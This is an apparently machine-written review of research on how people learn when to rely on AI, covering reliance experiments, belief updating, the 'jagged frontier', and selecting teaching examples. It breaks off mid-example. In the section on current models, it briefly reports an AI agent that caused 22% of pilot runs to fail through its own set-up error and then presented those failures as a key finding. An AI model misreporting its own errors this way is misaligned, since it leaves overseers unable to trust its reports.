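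These findings strengthen the case that one conjunction is easier to learn than two. Bansal and colleagues tested far fewer rules and players than Feldman did, but their rules have complexities of 2 and 4, so Feldman's results predict the difference they found. The higher scores for conjunctions with more literals don't necessarily contradict Feldman's results, even though "small red circle" is more complex than "circle". Feldman mainly compared rules that picked out the same number of objects, while each added literal in CAJA halves the number of kinds on which Marvin fails.

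Feldman's participants had an easier job in one way than a CAJA player, who sees one object at a time and has to decide what to do before knowing the rule. They saw all the objects already sorted. Feldman's rules also had no exceptions, so his results can't show how people cope with stochastic errors. In *The logic of human learning*, a commentary on the study, Chater (2000) called the result important but the domain restricted, and asked how far the result would generalise. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) found that the length of a category's description also predicted how well people learned a wide range of two-dimensional categories, including highly irregular ones.

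### How simple are real models' errors?

There is little evidence on how parsimonious the error boundaries of real models are, and some of it is discouraging. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, describe an AI agent that learned to play the Atari game Amidar about as well as a person. It dodged enemies and seemed to have a strategy. But its score collapsed when the researchers removed some of the enemies, moved its starting position or marked part of the board as already visited, even though none of these changes made the game harder. The researchers concluded that it had memorised good moves for familiar situations. A user who had watched only ordinary games could not have predicted these failures.

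An agent's training method affects how brittle it becomes. Druce and colleagues trained agents on 10,000 variants of another game, CoinRun, and tested them on new variants. An agent trained with the method they had used for Amidar coped with 80% of the new variants, and one trained with a different method coped with 90%.

Druce and colleagues tested whether people could learn an AI's strengths and weaknesses in a small version of the strategy game StarCraft 2. Players defended a base with two groups of soldiers and could hand one group to an AI that was useful in some situations and harmful in others. The researchers found no evidence that players' mental models or scores improved significantly until players received explanations of the AI's behaviour. Players began with strong expectations based on the AI opponents in commercial games, so the complexity of the AI's errors may not have been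 the only obstacle.

These agents are several years old, and today's language models fail in different ways. Anthis and colleagues call the models' abilities "jagged" because they can fail at tasks that people find easy, such as a reworded riddle, and succeed at tasks that people find hard. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) reports that attempts to find failure patterns in language models and teach them to users have not fully succeeded. Newer models make fewer errors on many tasks, but their remaining errors do not necessarily follow a simpler rule.

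Researchers could measure parsimony in real models more directly by counting the paths a decision tree needs to capture most of a model's errors. A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of questions, and each path through it is a conjunction of conditions, so needing more paths would suggest a more complex error boundary. Bansal and colleagues mention earlier work by Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018), who used decision trees to help developers see where a model fails.

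How random the errors look depends partly on how long a rule the user can remember. Suppose Marvin always fails on small circles and on five other specific kinds of object. A player who memorises the whole list sees a clean boundary, while one who remembers only "small circles" also sees errors that the rule doesn't explain. Users of real systems probably see many such errors, since they can't memorise a long list of exceptions. The two-sided version of CAJA therefore resembles ordinary use most closely, but its payoffs also make its result the hardest to interpret. *Navigating AI Errors* (July 2026), in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting, noted that little research had yet compared different patterns of AI error.

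Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers choosing between two about equally accurate models pick the one whose errors are less random. They add that a small loss of accuracy can be worthwhile if users find the errors easier to predict. The advantage could be large in CAJA, where a player who knows exactly when an 80% accurate Marvin fails earns $3.20 per 100 objects. A completely unpredictable Marvin would have to be 96% accurate for a player who accepted everything to earn as much. A player who noticed only half of the predictable Marvin's errors would earn $1.60, and an unpredictable Marvin would need only 88% accuracy to match that.

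## How do people learn an AI's weak spots from experience?

In the simplest CAJA games, Marvin fails on only one kind of object, but players still have to work out the rule from mistakes that cost them money. Bansal and colleagues published a round-by-round record of one player's choices in a game where the screen showed three features of each object and Marvin failed on every small circle.

Early on, the player accepted Marvin's answer on a small red circle and lost 16 cents. They then began to override Marvin on small red circles, but lost money three times by accepting its answers on small blue circles before they began to override those too. Later they again accepted a wrong answer on a small red circle. From then on they made the best choice every time. Most of their wrong decisions came before about round 45. The five mistakes above cost them 80 cents, as much as 20 correct recommendations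 would earn.

The player's first belief was over-fitted, or too narrow. A belief can also be over-generalised, or too broad, or it can have both faults. For example, someone who distrusts all small red objects will override correct answers on small red squares and accept wrong ones on small blue circles.

Players tend to correct an over-fitted belief, because they keep losing 16 cents on the objects it leaves out. With an over-generalised belief, the player computes the answer, neither gains nor loses money, and can find out that Marvin was right only by comparing its recommendation with the computed answer. Outside the game, that comparison may be impossible. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) gives the example of college admissions, where a college never finds out how an applicant it turned down would have done there.

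Bansal and colleagues describe the player as surprised and confused by the blue circles, and think the last mistake led the player to combine the earlier lessons. That is plausible, but the record contains only the player's choices. The last mistake could have been a lapse of attention, or the player may have replaced a rule about red circles with one about blue circles.

Players' average regret fell over the rounds, though it stayed higher in rounds where Marvin was wrong. Bansal and colleagues show the decline in a graph without giving figures. Growing caution alone would probably not produce this decline. When Marvin is right 80% of the time, accepting everything and computing everything both earn nothing on average, so a player can do better only by knowing something about which objects Marvin gets wrong. The average doesn't show whether each player learned gradually, because it would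 also fall smoothly if players discovered the rule suddenly but at different times.

### How far should one failure move a belief?

People can learn how often an AI is right more easily than where it fails. Bayes' rule, from probability theory, provides a standard for learning how often it is right. The rule combines what someone believed beforehand (the *prior*) with new evidence to give an updated belief (the *posterior*).

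Suppose a user starts out estimating that an AI is 80% accurate, and holds that estimate as firmly as if they had already seen it succeed 8 times and fail twice. They then see 5 successes and 5 failures. Bayes' rule adds the counts together, so the new estimate is (8 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 65%. A person who updates half as much moves 7.5 points instead of 15, and ends at 72.5%.

In general, with a prior worth *a* successes and *b* failures, the estimate after *s* successes in *n* new cases is

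(a + s) / (a + b + n)

The sum a + b measures how firmly the person holds the prior. If the prior had been worth 80 successes and 20 failures, the same ten cases would have moved the estimate only to 77%. The formula also shows that a sharp reaction to failure can be reasonable. With a prior of 8 successes and 2 failures, one failure lowers the estimate by 7 points, while one success raises it by only 2.

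Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people with this standard. They had 240 US adults work with a simulated AI assistant on three ten-item tasks, presented in random order. The researchers scripted the assistant to get 30% of the grammar items right, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the questions about pictures. For each item, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and the AI's, and estimated the chance that the AI would get the next item right.

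Before each task, the researchers asked participants what they would believe after one success and after one failure, to measure how firm each prior was. For example, if someone starts at 80% and expects to drop to 73% after a failure, their prior carries as much weight as about ten observed cases.

Participants' beliefs moved in the right direction, but only 0.52 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. That figure is based on only 3,430 updates because many answers to the hypothetical questions failed the strictest quality checks. With looser checks, or with standard priors in place of the unusable answers, the figure was between 0.47 and 0.49. The benchmark depends on people's forecasts of their own reactions, so people who overestimate how strongly they would react to a failure will look slow to learn.

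Beliefs also carried over between tasks. Participants who ended one task with a 10-point higher opinion of the AI began the next with an opinion about 3 points higher, or 4 in a simpler analysis. Some people are more optimistic about AI, which could explain part of this. But when the researchers left stated beliefs out of the analysis, the next starting belief was also predicted by the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task, which depended on the random order of tasks. Biswas and colleagues count any carryover as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since good work on one task is at least weak evidence about the same assistant's work on another.

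Participants relied on the AI more when they believed in it more. In an analysis that included both belief in the AI and self-confidence, a 10-point increase in belief raised the odds of letting the AI answer by about 21%, and a 10-point increase in self-confidence lowered them by about 14%. If someone would otherwise delegate half the time, 10 more points of belief would raise that to about 55%.

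Over longer periods, people can also react too strongly. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, reanalysed three experiments in which students classified ships with help from an automated aid. The aid's reliability changed without warning for most of the 240 students in the analysis. After each ship, they saw whether the aid had been right and estimated the chance that it would be right next time. Their estimates followed the aid's true reliability with a delay and never fully caught up, but they also depended heavily on the latest outcome.

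Strickland and colleagues fitted several models of learning to each student's estimates. One was the *delta rule*, in which a person moves their estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest outcome, counting a success as 100% and a failure as 0%. After one failure, an estimate of 80% falls to 77.6% if the fraction is 3%, and to 52% if it is 35%. The model that fitted best in seven of the eight conditions combined a slow learner with a fast one. It used the slow estimate unless the two estimates differed greatly, which would suggest that the aid had changed. The Bayesian model, which gives every past case equal weight, was clearly the best for at most 9% of the classifiable students in any condition. In one condition, where the aid's reliability dipped slightly and then recovered, a model with no learning was the best for 47%.

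The same person can update slowly and still react strongly to recent events. If their prior belief counts as much as ten cases, Bayes' rule gives the first new case a weight of 1/11, or 9%, the tenth 5% and the hundredth 0.9%. Someone who always gives the latest case 3% would therefore learn too slowly over the ten items of a task in the study by Biswas and colleagues, but would overreact to new cases after about two dozen. Giving recent cases extra weight makes sense if the AI may have changed, as it can after an update.

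These experiments measured beliefs about how often an AI is right across a whole task. To learn where it fails, a user in effect needs a separate estimate for each kind of input, and has less evidence for each estimate.

### First impressions

The order in which users see an AI's strengths and weaknesses may also affect what they learn. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, analysed data from 110 students who used a video-search tool to check whether kitchen staff were following a list of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The tool recognised some things well, including carrots, and others badly, including pineapples. About half the students began with four rules that showed the tool's strengths, and the rest with four that showed its weaknesses.

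Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first made fewer mistakes about the rules. But they underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at, and were less confident in those estimates. The order accounted for about 6% of the variation in mistakes and a similar share of the variation in the estimates. It made no significant difference to estimates for the things the tool recognised badly. Students correctly predicted whether the tool would match particular video frames to a search about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and the order made no significant difference to these predictions. Some students also saw explanations of the tool's results, which made them more confident in their predictions but no more accurate.

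So the group with the less accurate picture of the tool got better results. Nourani and colleagues suggest that early failures led students to rely more on themselves. These students could watch the videos, so distrusting the tool did them little harm. Both groups ran about the same number of searches per rule, so the students who saw early failures had not abandoned the tool.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani et al., 2026) found much weaker effects in two larger experiments with 713 people. Participants saw blurred photographs in which an AI had supposedly drawn a box around a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the AI was right on 60% of the 40 images. Its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for some participants, fell from 80% to 40% for others, and stayed constant for the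 rest. The order visibly affected mainly hard images with a misplaced box. On those images, participants' boxes overlapped the AI's by 19% on average if the AI had started badly and by 24% otherwise. Ratings of the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness were almost identical across the groups.

In the second experiment, the AI was right on 40%, 60% or 80% of the images in a first session. The researchers then told all participants that they had updated the AI and showed them the same second session, in which it was right on 60%. The first session had no significant effect on average overlap with the AI's boxes in the second, which was 63%, 62% and 61%. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear of an update. But everyone heard the announcement, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of seeing 40 new images. Participants could also usually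 find the face themselves, so their beliefs about the AI had less room to affect their answers.

### Learning without being told the answers

In all these experiments, people could find out whether the AI was right. When they can't, they may judge it by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin had 301 Mechanical Turk workers predict whether people at speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. Participants gave an answer, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. They never learned the correct answers.

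The first 20 cases were ones on which people felt confident, according to a pilot study. Most people had got 14 of them right and 6 wrong. Each participant worked with one of three models, all of which were right on 14 cases. The models differed in how often they agreed with the majority of people in the pilot:

| Cases on which the model agrees with the majority | Majority's 6 mistakes that the model avoids | Best possible score for someone who answers like the majority |
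|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 0 | 14 |
| 14 of 20 | 3 | 17 |
| 8 of 20 | 6 | 20 |

The last column is calculated from the design and assumes a participant who always knows when to take the model's advice. Such a person would have gained nothing from the model that always agreed and the most from the one that agreed least.

Participants preferred models that agreed with them. On ten further cases, all three models gave the same predictions, but participants who had worked with the most agreeable model were more likely to switch to its answer than those who had worked with the least agreeable one (a difference of 0.49 standard deviations). They followed it more whether it was right or wrong, and they thought it was more accurate.

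People who know a subject can reasonably judge a model by how often it agrees with them. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the person and the model make mistakes independently. Someone who is right 90% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate model in 74% of cases and with a 60% accurate one in 58%. Someone who is right half the time will agree with each model in half of all cases, so they can't tell from agreement which is more accurate. The method also fails when the person and the model make the same mistakes, as they did here.

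In a second experiment with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants the model's accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. Accuracy then affected how much people relied on the model, and how often they had agreed with it earlier no longer had a significant effect. A third experiment, again without feedback, varied how confident people were when they disagreed with the model. Confident disagreement reduced reliance only among people who had mostly agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about.

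Feedback may have less effect when the AI argues its case. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed questions with a language model that tried to persuade them. Some learned that it had argued for a false answer four rounds in a row, but their reliance on it fell to about chance level only if they were already very confident in their own answer.

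### Why rare errors take longer to learn

People learn little about an AI's failures from feedback if they rarely see it fail. If an AI errs at rate *p*, a user can expect three failures in 3/*p* cases.

| Error rate | Cases needed to expect three failures | Chance of seeing no failure in 15 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15 | 4% |
| 5% | 60 | 46% |
| 1% | 300 | 86% |

Three is only a rough guide, but one failure is seldom enough. If Marvin fails on a small red circle, the cause could be any one of the three features, any pair, or all three, which makes seven possible rules. Successes narrow these down. A correct answer on a small blue square rules out small size alone as the cause, provided that Marvin's errors follow a consistent rule. When errors are partly random, a success is much weaker evidence.

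If a fifth of the objects in the recorded CAJA game were small circles, the player had seen about nine of them by round 45. If only one object in a hundred were a small circle, seeing nine would take about 900 rounds.

Users also have to notice the failures. If an AI gets 1% of its answers wrong, someone who asks it 20 questions a day and checks every answer would find an average of three failures in 15 days. If they checked one answer in ten, they would need 150 days to find as many.

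A single-session experiment would miss learning at that pace, and there is little evidence from longer studies. The five-day radio study by Kulesza and colleagues tested users' understanding of how the system worked, not of where it failed. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed people's use of AI in three waves and reports that their trust may have shifted towards overreliance on AI for complex technical tasks. A rise in trust would not show whether those users had become better at telling which answers to doubt.

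## How do people guess about tasks on which they have not seen the AI work?

A language model can attempt almost any task that someone can put into words, so even regular users have seen it do only a few of the things they might ask of it. A business owner who has watched a model summarise meeting notes, and wonders whether it can also answer clients' emails, has to guess from how well it handled the notes.

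Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people make such guesses the *human generalization function*. They write it as

b(x | x′, f)

Here f is the model, x′ is a question the person has seen it answer, and x is a question they haven't. The function returns the person's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that the model will answer x correctly. Subtracting their estimate from before they saw any answer shows how much the answer to x′ changed it.

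### How a more capable model can give worse results

Developers usually test a model on a fixed set of questions. A model that can answer everything another model can, and more, will score at least as well on any fixed set. But it may score worse when people choose the questions, because their choice depends on what they believe the model can do.

Vafa and colleagues give the example of two models that can both do all arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else. The stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. Someone who tries the weaker model correctly concludes that it can only do arithmetic, but someone who tries the stronger one concludes that it can do any maths, and gives it single-variable problems too.

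Suppose the user has 60 questions on arithmetic, 20 on single-variable calculus and 20 on multivariable calculus. The last column of the table uses the payoffs from CAJA, where the user earns 4 cents for accepting a right answer, loses 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earns nothing for a question they keep.

| | Questions given to the model | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
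| Weaker model, used for arithmetic | 60 | 60 | 0 | 100% | $2.40 |
| Stronger model, used for all maths | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% | $0 |
| Stronger model, used only for what it can do | 80 | 80 | 0 | 100% | $3.20 |

The user who trusts the stronger model with everything gets 20 more right answers than the user of the weaker model, but loses more money on the 20 wrong answers than the extra right ones earn. If a wrong answer cost only 4 cents, both users would earn $2.40. If it cost less, the stronger model would be the better choice even for someone who misjudged it.

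Vafa and colleagues also prove that such a reversal is possible for any pair of models like this, as long as the stronger one fails at something and the weaker one succeeds at something. Their proof uses a hypothetical user who gives the stronger model only a question it gets wrong, and the weaker model only a question it gets right. Real users might rarely choose that badly, so the size of the problem depends on how people generalise.

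### What people infer from one answer

Vafa and colleagues ran an online survey in which respondents estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. Respondents then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in MMLU, which covers school, university and professional subjects, and BIG-Bench Hard, which consists largely of reasoning puzzles. Both are standard collections of tests for language models.

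When the researchers paired questions at random, most people didn't change their estimates. For instance, they learned nothing about the AI's arithmetic from its right answer about a television sitcom. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used mostly those pairs in later rounds. They collected 18,972 judgements in total. Each of the last 492 combines the answers of at least eight people.

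BERT learned to predict people's reactions fairly well. Given one pair of questions that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, it correctly identified which pair had changed them about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a formula based only on whether the model's first answer was right. People's guesses therefore follow patterns that depend on what the questions are about.

People changed their estimates more often after wrong answers than after right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs, BERT predicted an average 46% chance that someone would change their estimate after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. These percentages don't measure how much the estimates changed. A right answer to a basic question about colour would probably not affect what people expected on a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer might. This asymmetry can be reasonable for people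 who already expect success, as with the Bayesian estimates described earlier.

Some of the inferences were wrong. People who saw a model correctly work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do a basic sum, but Llama-2 70B, released in 2023, failed at the sum despite getting the economics right. It also solved a puzzle about which footballer was playing where but failed on another that differed by only a few words.

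### Were people more wrong about better models?

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight language models on how well their right and wrong answers matched people's expectations. For each question, the score is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and b is the person's belief that it would be right. The weight α is how much more a wrong answer matters than a right one. Someone with weight α should use the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which Vafa and colleagues call the deployment threshold. CAJA's payoffs correspond to an α of 4 and a threshold of 80%. The researchers divided each model's total by the highest total it could have reached, so a perfect match scores 1.

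| | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca 7B | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at a threshold of 50% and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence and lead them to use the models too widely where mistakes have serious consequences.

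The evidence for that conclusion is thin. GPT-4 still had the best score at the 90% level, and at 99% the best and worst of the eight models differed by only 0.013. The scores come from 500 random pairs of questions, and the researchers give no margins of error. At 99%, a model's score depends almost entirely on the questions it got wrong, and subtracting the score from 1 gives roughly people's average belief that it would get those questions right. That was about 61% for Alpaca and 62% for GPT-4. Someone who needed to be 99% sure would not use either model with a belief that low. Dividing by the highest possible total also hides the fact that a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes.

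The beliefs in these scores are also estimates. BERT predicted whether seeing one answer would change a person's mind, and the researchers then adjusted the belief using averages from the survey. Because the respondents had judged unnamed models, GPT-4 could raise expectations only by getting the first question right more often. People who know which model they are using may have different expectations. All eight models are far weaker than current ones, so the comparison is mainly useful as a demonstration of how such a mismatch could be measured.

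In a smaller test with chemistry questions and logic puzzles, Vafa and colleagues compared people's guesses about language models with their guesses about other people. Respondents didn't know whether a human or an AI had produced the answer they saw. When they felt confident that the next answer would be right, it was right more often if it came from a human.

### Expecting an AI to find hard what people find hard

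People may judge an AI less accurately because they judge it as they would a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call this *human projection* in *Human Learning about AI*. Someone who projects assumes that the same questions are hard for people and for the AI, and treats each answer as a sign of a single general ability.

That reasoning works well with people. Suppose a strong student gets 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, and a weak student gets 80% and 20%. A teacher who doesn't know which of them wrote a test starts by giving each a 50% chance. A wrong answer to an easy question lowers the chance that it was the strong student to 5%, but a wrong answer to a hard question lowers it only to 33%. A right answer raises it to 75% if the question was hard, but only to 55% if it was easy. If an AI's mistakes are unrelated to what people find hard, a failure on an easy question is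 no worse a sign than a failure on a hard one.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured a question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, got 82% of the questions right and did about equally well on easy and hard ones. The 911 participants who predicted its performance expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions right, which was too high, and about 65% of the hardest, which was too low.

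Participants judging ChatGPT lowered their estimates for hard questions about half as much as those judging another person, partly because people thought ChatGPT was better at maths overall. The most optimistic tenth of those judging a person lowered their estimates by about as much as those judging ChatGPT did.

Participants also saw whether ChatGPT had answered one question correctly, and then revised their estimate for another, difficult question. According to the fitted trend, a success on a hard question raised their estimates about 13 percentage points more than a success on an easy one. A failure on an easy question lowered them about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

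Dreyfuss and Raux compare these beliefs with those of someone who expects ChatGPT to do equally well on tasks that people find easy and tasks that people find hard. That is a demanding standard, because the participants hadn't seen ChatGPT's results, and it's reasonable to guess that an unfamiliar system will have more trouble with harder maths. Projection is more clearly a mistake if people keep doing it after seeing evidence against it.

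A second experiment therefore gave 117 people plenty of feedback. They assigned 60 maths questions, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and saw whether the one they chose answered correctly. The researchers selected blue questions that were easy for humans, who got 78% right, and green questions that were hard for humans, who got 23% right. The AI got 66% of each colour right. Participants then decided who should answer ten more questions of each colour.

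| Final decision | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Humans for blue, AI for green | 14.4 |
| AI for both | 13.2 |
| Humans for both | 10.1 |

Half the participants worked with an AI that had a name and appeared to type its answers, and the rest worked with a plainly described "black box". In the first group, 55% made the best choice and 34% used the AI for everything. In the second, 73% made the best choice and 15% used it for everything. Dreyfuss and Raux explain that people who see the AI do far better on hard questions infer that it is more able in general, and so must be better at easy ones too. In their trivia experiment, Kelly and colleagues similarly found that people expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others.

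Chance could explain some of the over-use. Someone who sent 15 blue questions to humans and 15 to the AI would often see the AI do as well as the humans or better, because the true gap is only 12 points. But chance affected both groups equally, so it doesn't easily explain why the human-like presentation led more people to use the AI for everything.

Projection also seems to be limited to related subjects. People in the survey by Vafa and colleagues often generalised from maths to physics but not to literature. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that this is because people see ability in maths and physics as more closely related.

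### When a mistake seems strange

People also apply human standards other than difficulty to an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 parents and expectant parents real conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, had misunderstood the question. One group saw misunderstandings that a person might have made, and the other saw stranger ones. For example, if a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Other parents had rated the two sets of answers as equally useless.

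The strange mistakes lowered people's expectations of Dewey by 80% more than the understandable ones did. Afterwards, 39% of the people who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones. About 6 people (1.3%) in the first group went on to use Dewey, compared with about 15 (3.3%) in the second. Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so their different opinions of it can't both have been accurate.

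An earlier study by Papenmeier and colleagues, *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2022), is consistent with this. Anthis and colleagues report that people in the study thought a model was less accurate when it made mistakes on tasks labelled "easy" than on tasks labelled "difficult" or "impossible".

### The jagged frontier

In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Dell'Acqua and colleagues used the term *jagged frontier* to describe how language models do well on hard tasks and fail on easy ones. They gave management consultants access to GPT-4. According to Dreyfuss and Raux, the consultants became less productive when they misjudged whether a task was beyond the model.

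In the diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues, failures on simple diagrams lowered people's bids to use the tool barely more than failures on complex ones did. If people take an AI's failures on easy tasks as a particularly bad sign, the difference should have been larger.

Average bids fell as the number of failures rose, from 27 cents after one to 21 after five, but by less than the evidence seemed to justify. The tool had succeeded on 90%, 70% or 50% of the ten diagrams, and each later success was worth 50 cents. If participants had expected the same success rate to continue, and had cared only about their average winnings, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents instead of 6. But participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so their bids also depended on how well they thought they could do that.

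This result may differ from that of Dreyfuss and Raux because the diagrams varied much less in difficulty than the maths questions. The diagrams had between three and seven connected boxes, and most people could draw any of them, whereas the maths questions ranged from ones that everybody got right to ones that 92% of people got wrong. The diagram experiment also can't rule out an effect of 2 or 3 cents, about as much as two more failures lowered the bids.

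Participants' beliefs about how much AI helps them may have changed even where their bids did not. Their answers to questions asked before and after the task became less favourable when the failures were on simple diagrams, but the evidence is weak because the difference was significant only on a one-sided test (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones. People who follow AI more closely showed no such difference, perhaps because they already expected odd mistakes.

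Anthis and colleagues explain their result by distinguishing alignment with users' expectations from clarity about what the AI can do. Alignment makes clarity easier to achieve, because users can generalise from a few examples when an AI behaves as they expect. But users can also achieve clarity through long experience, or because the pattern is obvious, as it was in the diagram experiment.

If this explanation is right, people will tolerate strange failures as long as they can predict them. Anthis and colleagues propose to test it by making an AI fail either at random or in response to something few people would notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels. They expect these failures to discourage people more than failures on easy tasks do.

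### How uneven are current models?

Newer models have overcome many of the failures that made the jagged frontier famous, but their abilities are still uneven. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of general capability. Someone who judged the models by that index alone could expect too much of them.

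Strength in one subject can also be a poor guide to strength in another. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics, but scored 164 for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. These gaps are small, and both models are very capable in both subjects.

Failures on open-ended work are harder to anticipate. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of Epoch's tests, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its staff. Models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped that task from the test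 and now partly automates it. But when the researchers asked it to design a graphic in Epoch's style, with many examples to follow, the result was cluttered. A user who had seen only the basic charts could easily have expected a better graphic.

While running a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who assumes that tasks are as hard for an AI as they are for people would not expect a system with record scores in mathematics to overlook a fault in its own set-up.

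AI also does poorly at research that calls for new ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15% of the improvement that the human researchers' technique produced.

People may also misjudge how much AI helps with simple tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared easy and difficult versions of 12 kinds of task, such as writing a thank-you note, and found that people overestimate the benefits of using AI on simple tasks. This error is different from expecting wrong answers to be right. An AI can write a good thank-you note and still save little time, because the note is quick to write by hand.

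Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, argues that the newest models' unevenness is harder to describe because it no longer consists of simple errors. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship and coauthor of the paper that introduced the jagged frontier, asked Fable 5.2 to build a website recreating a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick found no major factual errors, but the first version was dull and the second was a childish game. Fable 5.2 also wrote confident explanations of the poems' rhythm and word choice without taking account of what Auden had said about them. A user who didn't know Auden's views would have had little reason to question these explanations. Fable 5.2 fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

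## Can selected examples teach users when to rely on an AI?

Users generalise from the examples they encounter, which may be few or misleading. A developer who has tested the AI on hundreds of cases could choose better examples and show them to users during *onboarding*, the training people get before they start working with an AI. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) proposes a method in which an algorithm selects a few teaching examples and users write down a lesson from each.

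### A model of the learner

To choose examples well, a developer has to predict what a person will learn from each one. Mozannar and colleagues represent the person's mental model as a *rejector*, a function r that returns 1 if the person will use the AI's answer and 0 if they will answer themselves. If Z is what the person sees of a case and A is what the AI tells them about it, then

r(Z, A) = vote(B(Z)) if B(Z) contains at least one example

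r(Z, A) = g₀(Z, A) if B(Z) is empty

where B(Z) is the set of taught examples zᵢ for which K(Z, zᵢ) > γᵢ.

K measures how similar two cases seem to the person, and γᵢ is how similar a new case must be to example zᵢ for that example's lesson to apply. Mozannar and colleagues call γᵢ the example's radius, although a higher value means the lesson applies to a smaller region.

In words, a person facing a new case recalls the taught examples that are similar enough to it and does what they learned to do in those examples. If the lessons conflict, the person follows the one whose examples have the greater total similarity to the new case. If no example is similar enough, the person falls back on their *prior*, g₀, which is how they would have acted without training. For example, their prior might be to use the AI whenever they are unsure of their own answer.

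### Choosing the examples

The developer needs a set of practice cases with known answers that were not part of the AI's training data. For each case, the correct reliance decision depends on who is expected to do better:

rᵢ = 1 if the person's expected loss on case i is at least as large as the AI's, and 0 otherwise

The *loss* is a penalty for mistakes. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The method teaches something slightly different from the AI's error boundary, because an AI that often fails on some kind of case is still the better choice if the person fails on it more often.

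A *greedy* algorithm then builds the lesson plan one example at a time. It tries every practice case with every possible radius, calculates the loss the team would have if the person learned that lesson, and keeps the combination that lowers the loss most. It repeats the search, keeping the lessons already chosen, until it has enough examples. A consistency condition limits each radius by requiring at least a share α of the practice cases in the region to have the same correct decision as the example. With α = 1, the lesson has to be right for all of them.

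Suppose someone answers history questions with an AI's help, and two questions seem similar to them if the events are close in time. At first they never use the AI. On each of eight practice questions, either the person or the AI is right, but not both:

| Year of the event | 1100 | 1150 | 1200 | 1500 | 1550 | 1700 | 1720 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is right | AI | AI | AI | Person | Person | AI | AI | Person |

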